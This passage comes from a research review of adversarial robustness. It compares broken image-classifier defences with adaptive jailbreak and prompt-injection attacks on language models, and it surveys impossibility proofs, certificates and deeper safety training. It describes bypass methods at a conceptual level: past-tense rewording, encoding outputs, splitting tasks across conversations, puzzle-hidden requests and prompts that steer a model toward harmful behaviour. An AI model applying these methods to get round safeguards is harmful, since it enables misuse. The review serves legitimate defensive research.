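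Seven of the nine worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, who follow it to find changes that make the model misclassify an image. Such changes still existed, but the gradient no longer led to them. Some defences cleaned each image with a step that has no usable gradient. Because cleaning barely changes the image, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if that step did nothing. When a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

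Athalye and colleagues used such methods to reduce six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh to 55%. The network from Mądry and colleagues, which didn't rely on hiding the gradient, kept 47% accuracy.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also broke all 13 of the recent defences they attacked, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test.

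One of these defences deliberately made the network's output jagged, and its reported robust accuracy was 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone, by estimating the output's overall slope from thousands of nearby points. Another defence added noise to each image and checked for suspicious changes in the network's scores. It caught 71.4% of attacks in the original test, but none when Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, even under noise.

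A third defence relied on random sampling and misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the defence misclassified it. SAGE showed the same weakness under repeated sampling.

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. But no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues think adaptive testing can't be fully automated.

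### The same pattern in language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise on 12 defences for language models. Some of these defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email or web page so that a model working for someone else will follow them. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

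Nasr and colleagues used programs that generate attacks, score the results and improve the next round. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for one |
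| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 76% for one, over 80% for the other |

The 76% rose to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. In earlier tests, one model trained to resist prompt injections had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

These results are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is little evidence that a defence is robust. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks in particular, since most of the tests used prompt injections, although attacks on the two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. They also reveal little about the resources an attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and left the difficulty of breaking it for later work. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, against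 filters, the filter's own confidence score, which a company could withhold.

The failure of the trained defences is consistent with earlier results on image networks. Training on a fixed set of altered images never produced networks that resisted new attacks. Adversarial training helped because it searched for new worst-case alterations against the current network at every step. Developers who train a language model on last year's jailbreaks are repeating the fixed-set method that failed for images.

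They can't easily switch to the better one, because they have no automatic attack as reliable as projected gradient descent. A simple program finds attacks on image models far better than any person could, but people were still better at finding attacks on language models in 2025. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

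FAR.AI's leaderboard left out adaptive attacks, so this history also affects how much we can conclude from it. The clean results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that they resist known tricks and combinations of them, but many image defences had equally clean results before anyone designed attacks specifically against them.

### Thirty points in seven years

Adversarial training did keep improving. RobustBench runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every network, and its entries show how the record on CIFAR-10 has moved:

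| Year | Best robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The 2017 entry is the network from Mądry and colleagues, which scores a little lower here than in their own tests. The 2024 network still led the leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Another team added a component to that network and scored 75.28% in the standard test, but a stronger attack cut the figure to 73.10%, below the 2024 network's score on its own.

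The attack used to succeed on 56% of images, and still succeeds on 26% against the best network. That is real progress, and this defence was not suddenly broken, as most others were. But the improvement took seven years, even though the photographs were tiny and the attacker could change them only slightly.

The protection is also narrow. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection when the attacker is limited in a different way, such as by a cap on the total change to the image. It is similarly unclear whether training on one class of jailbreak protects against others, and the results for images were mostly discouraging.

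Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no attack, including any future one, can succeed within the budget. The guarantees have been weak so far. One network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Would more computing power solve it?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks to measure what extra computing buys. They fitted the best robust accuracy at each level of computing with a power law:

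$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computing})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent this small, ten times as much computing multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 90% would take more than $10^{17}$ times as much computing. That multiple is very rough because the exponent has only one significant digit, but the curve is clearly almost flat. Extra training images helped more than extra computing alone.

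They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One method had a published robust accuracy of 63.58%, but their version reached 59.92% despite careful checks. They suspect such methods depend on small details of the training setup.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that some of the difficulty came from poor use of computing. Earlier record-setting networks were too large and were trained on too few images. With a better balance between the two, a network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder beat it by about one percentage point using the same training computation. A larger network, trained on hundreds of millions of artificial images, set the 73.71% record.

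Their scaling law separates what developers can improve from what they can't. For artificial images of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the size of the network, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted this remaining loss into a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

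The ceiling that no amount of computing can remove may partly reflect images that people can't classify either, rather than a basic limit. When three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network, they often couldn't name the right class. Assuming they would have correctly labelled every image the network got right, they would have averaged 90.46% on the full test.

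The attack had sometimes changed what the picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their labels. Some had become unrecognisable, and for 39% of the 727, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Removing the 727 images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The close match between the two 90% figures deserves some caution, because one is an extrapolation far beyond any network yet trained and the other comes from three people who viewed images designed to fool a network. People might do worse against images designed to fool *them*. Still, the study gives good reason to think that much of the apparent limit comes from the test. But bad labels don't explain the remaining gap of 17 percentage points between people and the network.

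Jailbreak tests could create a false ceiling in the same way. If a benchmark includes requests that many people consider harmless, or its judge counts harmless replies as successes, even a perfect model will sometimes appear to fail.

### Accidental flaws or useful features?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained adversarial examples as a flaw in how networks add up evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice or use but that do help predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy learns to rely on these patterns, and an attacker can change them without visibly changing the picture.

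"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) is best known for an experiment that began with photographs altered invisibly so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat. The researchers labelled each altered photograph with the class the network had wrongly chosen, then trained a new network on these photographs. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

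Both explanations may be partly right. Preetum Nakkiran replied with altered images that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, which suggests that some adversarial examples just result from flaws in the network. In support of the other explanation, Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise objects from only some of the levels of detail that networks use.

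The explanations differ on whether making a network robust should reduce its accuracy. Removing a flaw needn't, but teaching the network to ignore useful patterns should lose some accuracy. The network from Mądry and colleagues did become less accurate, classifying 87.1% of unaltered images correctly. The 2024 record-holder loses less, at 93.7%, though Bartoldson and colleagues put the best undefended networks at nearly 100%.

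A language model may also rely on useful but unreliable cues. Questions about the past are probably less likely to come from someone planning a crime, so a model that treats the past tense as a sign of innocence may have learned a real pattern in its data. An attacker can exploit this by putting a harmful request in the past tense. If that is why the past-tense trick works, a model that learns to ignore tense will lose a useful signal, which would help explain why the repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo refused many more harmless requests.

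If the features explanation is right, attacks should also carry over between models trained on similar data, because those models will have learned the same cues. The evidence that jailbreaks carry over in this way is mixed. Nobody has yet run a version of the Ilyas experiment that would settle how far jailbreaks depend on such cues, so applying the explanation to them remains an analogy.

### Where the comparison fails

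The min-max formula needs a set of allowed changes $S$ and a loss $L$, and jailbreaks provide neither. Rando and colleagues explain that images need a cap on the size of the change because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog also changes the right answer, so it isn't an attack. Jailbreaks have no such cap, so every possible text belongs in $S$. Even then, it isn't clear what counts as an attack. A user who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it will get a harmful reply but learn nothing from it.

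There is no formula for harm, so researchers who search for jailbreaks automatically have to maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply opens with agreement. Text is also made of separate words, and an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can change a pixel. Rando and colleagues say that automatic search over text is therefore often close to random search, and that developers can't train against the true worst case because they have no good way to find it.

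Language models may still have an advantage over image classifiers, because if a model internally represents a request as harmful, its developer can watch for that signal whatever the wording. Rando and colleagues discuss this hope but point out that researchers once built similar detectors for altered images, and later attacks defeated them. The attack that matched the scores of an ordinary photograph shows how. A jailbreak might likewise make a request look harmless to the detector while the model still interprets it correctly. This is harder to do with text alone than with pixels, especially for an attacker who can't see inside the model.

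The image tests are also harsher than real use in some ways. The attacker gets the network's weights, unlimited time and no penalty for failed attempts. A company that hosts a language model can keep the weights secret, add filters and close accounts. A robust accuracy of 74% therefore doesn't mean that an outsider could jailbreak a hosted model on a quarter of requests. But someone who runs an open-weight model at home has almost exactly the access that the image tests assume.

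Rando and colleagues also consider the more favourable view that the field looks stuck only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could define a toy problem for language too, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems for scientific work because they would let researchers measure progress, as they have on CIFAR-10. But an attacker doesn't have to respect the limit, and a model that resists every such prefix might still answer the same request when it is written in verse.

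## Do any proofs show that full robustness is impossible?

Researchers have proved that some models and defences must fail on some inputs. Each proof depends on assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker, and many of these assumptions don't hold for real systems. Most of the proofs also don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to find a failure, which matters more for security than whether one exists.

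### In many dimensions, errors are never far away

One family of proofs comes from geometry. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a toy problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The data points lie on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere each point is on.

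A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that followed the gradient found errors an average of only 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem shows that some closeness is unavoidable for any model that gets a fixed share of the inner sphere wrong. If the model is right on a share $p$ of that sphere, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

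$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For a model that is right 99% of the time in 500 dimensions, this is $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.10.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which shows that of all error regions with a given area, a round cap at one pole has the largest average distance from the rest of the sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so a cap with only 1% of the area extends almost to the equator. Most points are therefore a short distance from the cap, and an error region of any other shape would be even closer on average.

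The argument is easier to check when each coordinate of the input independently follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the exact theorem for this case. If a share $\mu$ of inputs, less than half, are errors, then half of all inputs lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error.

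Suppose that a model gets 1% of inputs wrong. The defender does best if all these errors lie beyond a flat boundary, for example where the first coordinate is above $2.33\sigma$. An input whose first coordinate $t$ is below $2.33\sigma$ is then $2.33\sigma - t$ from the nearest error. Since $t$ is positive for half of all inputs, half of them lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values, and a typical input with that many dimensions has length $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\sigma$. So a change of about 4% of a typical input's length is enough to make the model wrong on half of all inputs.

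| Share of inputs that are errors | Half of all inputs lie within | As a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.33\sigma$ | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | $3.09\sigma$ | 5.6% |
| One in a million | $4.75\sigma$ | 8.6% |
| One in a billion | $6.00\sigma$ | 10.8% |

Making errors ten million times rarer increases the distance to the nearest error by less than a factor of three. This would not be a problem in three dimensions, because a typical input has length $1.7\sigma$ and the nearest error could be further away than that.

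Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so Ford and colleagues applied the theorem to photographs with Gaussian noise added. For the five networks they tested, the distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was close to the maximum the theorem allows. Adversarial training moved the errors further away, but mainly by making the network better at labelling noisy images.

A model with no errors at all escapes these theorems. Gilmer and colleagues trained one, using a network whose design suited the two spheres, and it learned a perfect boundary. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, therefore proved a result that depends on how widely the data is spread and not on the error rate. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each brightness value between 0 and 1. Take any class whose label the model assigns to at most half of the cube.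 A random image from that class is either misclassified or within distance $\varepsilon$ of a misclassified image, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the class's highest density at any point, relative to an even spread over the cube. The proof again expands a region, this time the set of points labeled as other classes. This region fills at least half of the cube, so in many dimensions nearly all of the cube lies within a short distance of it.

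If the class were spread evenly, $U$ would be 1, and at least 99.97% of its images would be misclassified or within distance 1 of an error. For comparison, the diagonal of the cube is 55 for images of CIFAR-10's size. But if $U$ were 10,000, the formula would guarantee nothing at distance 1. Real photographs are extremely concentrated, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, and nobody knows $U$ for them. The bound is also weak when the limit is on how much the attacker can change each pixel, which is the usual rule in tests on CIFAR-10.

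Shafahi and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable in general, because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how we measure a change. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the geometric argument alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

Gilmer and colleagues found evidence for that answer in handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but was 6.59 away from an average image. A real network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. Geometry alone therefore can't explain why that network was so fragile, and its developers had room to make it more robust without lowering its error rate.

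### Accuracy that depends on unreliable clues

Making a model more robust may also reduce its accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial task with one strong clue and many weak ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The strong clue equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the $d$ weak clues is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is tiny.

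A weak clue is nearly useless alone, but a classifier that averages 10,000 of them with $\eta = 0.03$ is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can turn each mean from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$, or the reverse. This shift is very small compared with the random variation in each clue, yet it makes the classifier choose the wrong label almost every time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most

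$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 95%, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both.

The proof relies on an attack that makes inputs with different labels look identical. If an input has label $+1$ and a correct strong clue, the attacker can shift its weak clues so that it looks exactly like an ordinary input with label $-1$ and a wrong strong clue. An accurate classifier answers $-1$ for such inputs, so it gets the attacked one wrong. If it answered $+1$ instead, it would make more mistakes on ordinary data.

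*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that real images aren't like this. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some brightness value, while the standard attack may change each value by only 0.031, so the attacker can't make a cat look identical to any dog in the dataset. The paper proves that whenever classes are this well separated, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust.

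That is also an existence proof, and it has the same weakness as the impossibility proofs. It requires knowing the distance to every possible image of a cat or dog, but developers have only a sample. The best network on CIFAR-10 reaches only 74% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for this gap, in particular because robust networks do much worse on new images than on their training images.

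In the models studied by *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the clues that an attacker can manipulate. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) shows that the bound of Tsipras and colleagues loosens if the attacker can't change some of the clues.

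This version of the trade-off may be the most relevant to jailbreaks. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can send the same question about a pathogen, word for word. A model that has only the text can't tell them apart, so it must either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. A verified identity would give the model information that the attacker can't change by rewording the question.

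### How large must a smooth network be?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network must be large to be smooth. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A small $L$ means that small changes to the input have small effects. For $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions and a network with $p$ parameters (here $p$ is no longer a probability), a network that fits the examples closely must have

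$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithms. With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, a million parameters are roughly enough to fit the data, but $L$ is then at least about 32. Bringing $L$ down to about 1 takes a billion parameters.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. In many dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, so it is very unlikely to match random labels. The chance that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $N$ functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most $N$ times as large, and a network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For any of them to fit, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

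The theorem requires randomness in the labels and covers only networks that fit the training data more closely than the real pattern allows, and so memorise some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that developers could avoid the conclusion by stopping training earlier. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread out much like a Gaussian. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that about $n$ parameters may be enough without this assumption. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have since extended the law to the usual classification losses.

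This law sets a minimum size for robust models but doesn't rule them out. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the estimate highly speculative because it requires a guess at how many dimensions photographs really vary in. Reaching the minimum size also doesn't guarantee robustness, and the larger open-weight language models resisted prefilling no better than the smaller ones.

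### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about language models themselves. They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ very small. But a model continues text in light of what came before, so a prompt works like evidence about which part is writing. If the prompt consists of sentences that $P_-$ would be much more likely to write than $P_+$, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of $P_-$ by about $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how different the two parts are. After enough sentences, the model behaves almost exactly like $P_-$. The theorem puts the required number of sentences at

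$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the model's average behaviour may still be from that of $P_-$.

Because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making the behaviour rarer helps very little. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20 for Meta's Llama models. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the attacker needs 4.3 sentences if $\alpha$ is about one in 66 million, and 6.7 if it is 160,000 times smaller.

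Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't stop the attack. If the developer gives the model standing instructions to behave well, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer has the model draft 1,000 replies and sends only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs $\log(1000)/\beta$, or 1.4, more sentences.

One fairly short prompt makes the bad behaviour *likely*, which is a stronger result than showing that any reply with a nonzero probability will appear after enough tries. The proof also gives a way to build the prompt, by sampling sentences from $P_-$. When Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, the model lost its trained agreeableness after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

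The theorem's weak point is the assumption that $P_-$ stays badly behaved and easy to tell apart from $P_+$ whatever the prompt contains. We can write any model as a mixture, but safety training might teach it to refuse when given a page of harmful text, and then no part of the mixture may satisfy that assumption. Nobody can extract the real $P_-$ from a model to check, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. Their experiments also tested traits such as agreeableness, not how accurately a model would explain a dangerous procedure. The theorem doesn't cover a model from which the developer has completely removed the behaviour, or a system with a filter that blocks long passages of harmful text.

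### What filters can't decide

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examine filters that judge text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it does is permissible. A perfect filter for requests that contain programs is therefore impossible. They accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but note that detecting malicious software has been hard in practice too.

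Their theorem about output filters has no such gap. Suppose that the model can follow any instruction to encode its answer, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. For any allowed text and any forbidden text of limited length, some code turns the forbidden one into the allowed one. Any text could therefore be a forbidden one in code, and the filter must either pass everything or block everything.

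The proof is correct, but it gives the filter a very hard task. A filter that also reads the user's message can see the instruction to encode the answer, and it can block any reply that isn't in a language it understands. The model can also refuse to encode anything harmful. Glukhov and colleagues say they have no matching proof for input filters.

A third argument is that an attacker can split some harmful tasks into harmless parts. Someone who wants a malicious program can request its components in separate conversations and then assemble them, as long as each component also has ordinary uses. Because each answer is acceptable on its own, a filter that checks one conversation at a time could prevent this only by refusing many ordinary requests.

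The attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the results, although the model may help with that too. Splitting is therefore most useful to people who already have some expertise. It also leaves a pattern across many requests that account monitoring might catch. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting a filter to recognise every bad text.

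Ball and colleagues (2025) proved a related limit for filters that are weaker than the model they protect. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions about how hard such puzzles are, and it shows that the problem exists for some possible models, not for every model. It doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, or one that reads the model's internal state after the model has solved the puzzle.

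### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. They prove that such a wrapper can't have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, which here means that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

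A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose each prompt is a number between 0 and 1 that is also its harm score, and a prompt is safe if its score is below 0.5. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 isn't safe, so the wrapper has failed on that prompt. The general proof extends this argument to any "connected" space, meaning one without gaps. The researchers checked the whole theory with the proof assistant Lean.

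This basic theorem shows a failure only at a single prompt exactly on the threshold, which doesn't matter if a reply at the threshold is still harmless. Bhatt and colleagues therefore add a stronger theorem. Near that prompt, a continuous wrapper can lower the harm score only gradually. If the score rises faster than the wrapper can lower it, a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold.

They tested this on a grid of 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With one smooth wrapper, the theorem predicted that three would remain unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. But this wrapper's changes hardly reduced the prompts' harm, so it was never likely to work well. Another wrapper, which wasn't continuous, could move prompts up to eight steps towards safety on the same grid, and it left none unsafe.

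A version of the theorem for finite sets does not assume continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. The resulting loss of information is hardly a drawback, since a wrapper can sensibly replace every harmful request with the same harmless text.

Bhatt and colleagues say they haven't ruled out safety training, changes to the model's design, blocklists, output filters, human review, or systems that may reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. These include nearly every safeguard companies use.

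### What a certificate can guarantee

Other proofs favour the defender. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's decision on a particular input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed a widely used method for images called randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, has the network label each copy and takes a majority vote.

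The certificate comes from the same geometry as the impossibility results. If the network labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies correctly, no change shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can overturn the vote. When 99% of the copies are right, this distance is $2.33\sigma$, the same as in the Gaussian example. There it was the maximum distance from half of the inputs to the nearest error, while here it is a minimum distance for any successful attack on the vote. More noise widens the guarantee only if the network can still recognise the image.

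Text has no direct equivalent of adding a little Gaussian noise. SmoothLLM, an early adaptation, randomly changes characters instead. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* that changing enough characters to give a meaningful guarantee often makes the prompt unreadable. Their method hides random tokens and has the model judge the rest. They also fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from these fragments.

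Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy shows the model a random 10 of them. If the attacker changes $R$ tokens, the copies that contain none of the changed tokens are unchanged. At worst, the attacker flips the model's verdict on all the rest. The refusal is guaranteed only if it still has more than half of the votes in that worst case.

| Tokens changed | Copies with no changed token | Votes for refusal needed beforehand |
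|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | more than 60% |
| 3 | 73% | more than 77% |
| 5 | 58% | more than 92% |
| 6 | 52% | more than 98% |
| 7 | 47% | no certificate possible |

So even a model that classifies fragments perfectly can't be certified against more than six changed tokens. If each copy contains half of the prompt, the model can't be certified against even one, because a changed token appears in half of the copies.

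Cheng and colleagues state a looser condition than this. With half of the tokens visible, it would certify that a refusal with 55% of the votes withstands one changed token, although that token could flip the votes of up to half of the copies. Their certified distances are therefore unreliable, but their measured results don't depend on that condition. On Llama-3, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for random character changes.

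Even a correct certificate of this kind covers very little of what jailbreakers do. It protects against changes to a few tokens in a prompt the model already refuses. Translating a request, writing it as verse or putting it in a story changes nearly every token. An attacker can also write a new prompt, which the certificate doesn't cover.

### A failure can exist and still be hard to find

A model can be fully robust to jailbreaks by refusing every request. Any proof that full robustness is impossible must therefore assume that the model is somewhat useful, and developers can often avoid the proof's conclusion by making the model slightly less useful.

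| What a real system can do | Assumption it breaks | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unclear or unreadable requests | The model must label every input, or the wrapper must leave every safe prompt unchanged | The model refuses more harmless requests |
| Work with text, which comes in separate words | Inputs form a space without gaps | The number of possible prompts is still enormous |
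| Limit the number of requests | The attacker can search for as long as it takes | Attackers can open more accounts or practise on another model |
| Check who is asking | The text is the only clue | Attackers can steal or fake an identity, and a trusted user can misuse access |
| Remove dangerous knowledge | The model can produce the harmful content at all | The model may work out the answer from general knowledge |

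A system that breaks one of a theorem's assumptions may still be unsafe, even though the theorem no longer proves it. For example, the Defense Trilemma's main theorem doesn't directly apply to text, because text is made of discrete words, yet people have jailbroken language models with text for years.

Most of these theorems establish only that a failure *exists*, which is the larger problem with inferring a practical limit from them. Every password-protected account has an input that opens it, but the account can still be secure if that input is hard enough to find. If the password is 20 random letters, there are about $2\times10^{28}$ possibilities, and an attacker who tries a million per second would need hundreds of trillions of years to go through them all.

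Jailbreaks have been far easier to find than such a password, but we know this from experiments, not from the theorems. How easily failures can be found also depends on the search method. In the network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the two spheres, random testing found no errors in 20 million tries, while following the gradient found them easily. A defender who has tested only at random could therefore think a failure is hard to find when it is easy to find with the gradient. A company that hides its model's weights keeps attackers from using the gradient but doesn't remove any failures.

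Wolf and colleagues come closest to bounding the effort an attack takes, because they put an upper limit on the prompt's length and explain how to build it. But the attacker first needs a good imitation of the model's badly behaved part, and the bound doesn't include the effort of obtaining one. Ball and colleagues give the attacker an efficient method, but only against filters weaker than the model. Splitting a task is easy for someone with the right expertise, but the theory doesn't measure how many attackers have it.

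To prove that jailbreaks will always be easy, researchers would need an upper bound on the tries and skill an attacker needs against *any* useful model with realistic safeguards. Proving that a system is secure would require a lower bound on both. Cryptographers get lower bounds by showing that anyone who broke their system could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. That approach requires an exact definition of a break, and there is no exact definition of a harmful answer.

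## How far have deeper training and added filters reduced the problem?

Nobody can yet prove that a useful language model is secure, so we judge defences by how well they withstand attacks. The most informative results come from attacks that the defence wasn't trained on, because these also test the shallow-training explanation. Filters provide less evidence about that explanation because they don't change the model, but the best-defended systems now depend on them.

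### Training past the first words

Qi and colleagues tried deeper training on Llama-2-7B, using safety examples that each paired a harmful request with a refusal. The refusal came first half the time, and otherwise followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

How much this training helped against attacks outside its examples depended on the test requests. Qi and colleagues tested each attack on two sets of requests. The success rate of GCG, the automatic search for adversarial strings, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set but only by about half on the other. The success rate of sampling with varied settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on one of its two sets. The model lost little usefulness. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

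Later methods suppress harmful text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared training in stages with a standard method on three models. Staged training suppressed harmful answers 2.7 times as strongly between their 20th and 100th tokens, and models trained this way resisted prefilling better.

GCG still worked on almost a fifth of requests after the deeper training that Qi and colleagues tried. Either that training was still too shallow, or GCG also exploits another weakness.

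### Circuit breakers

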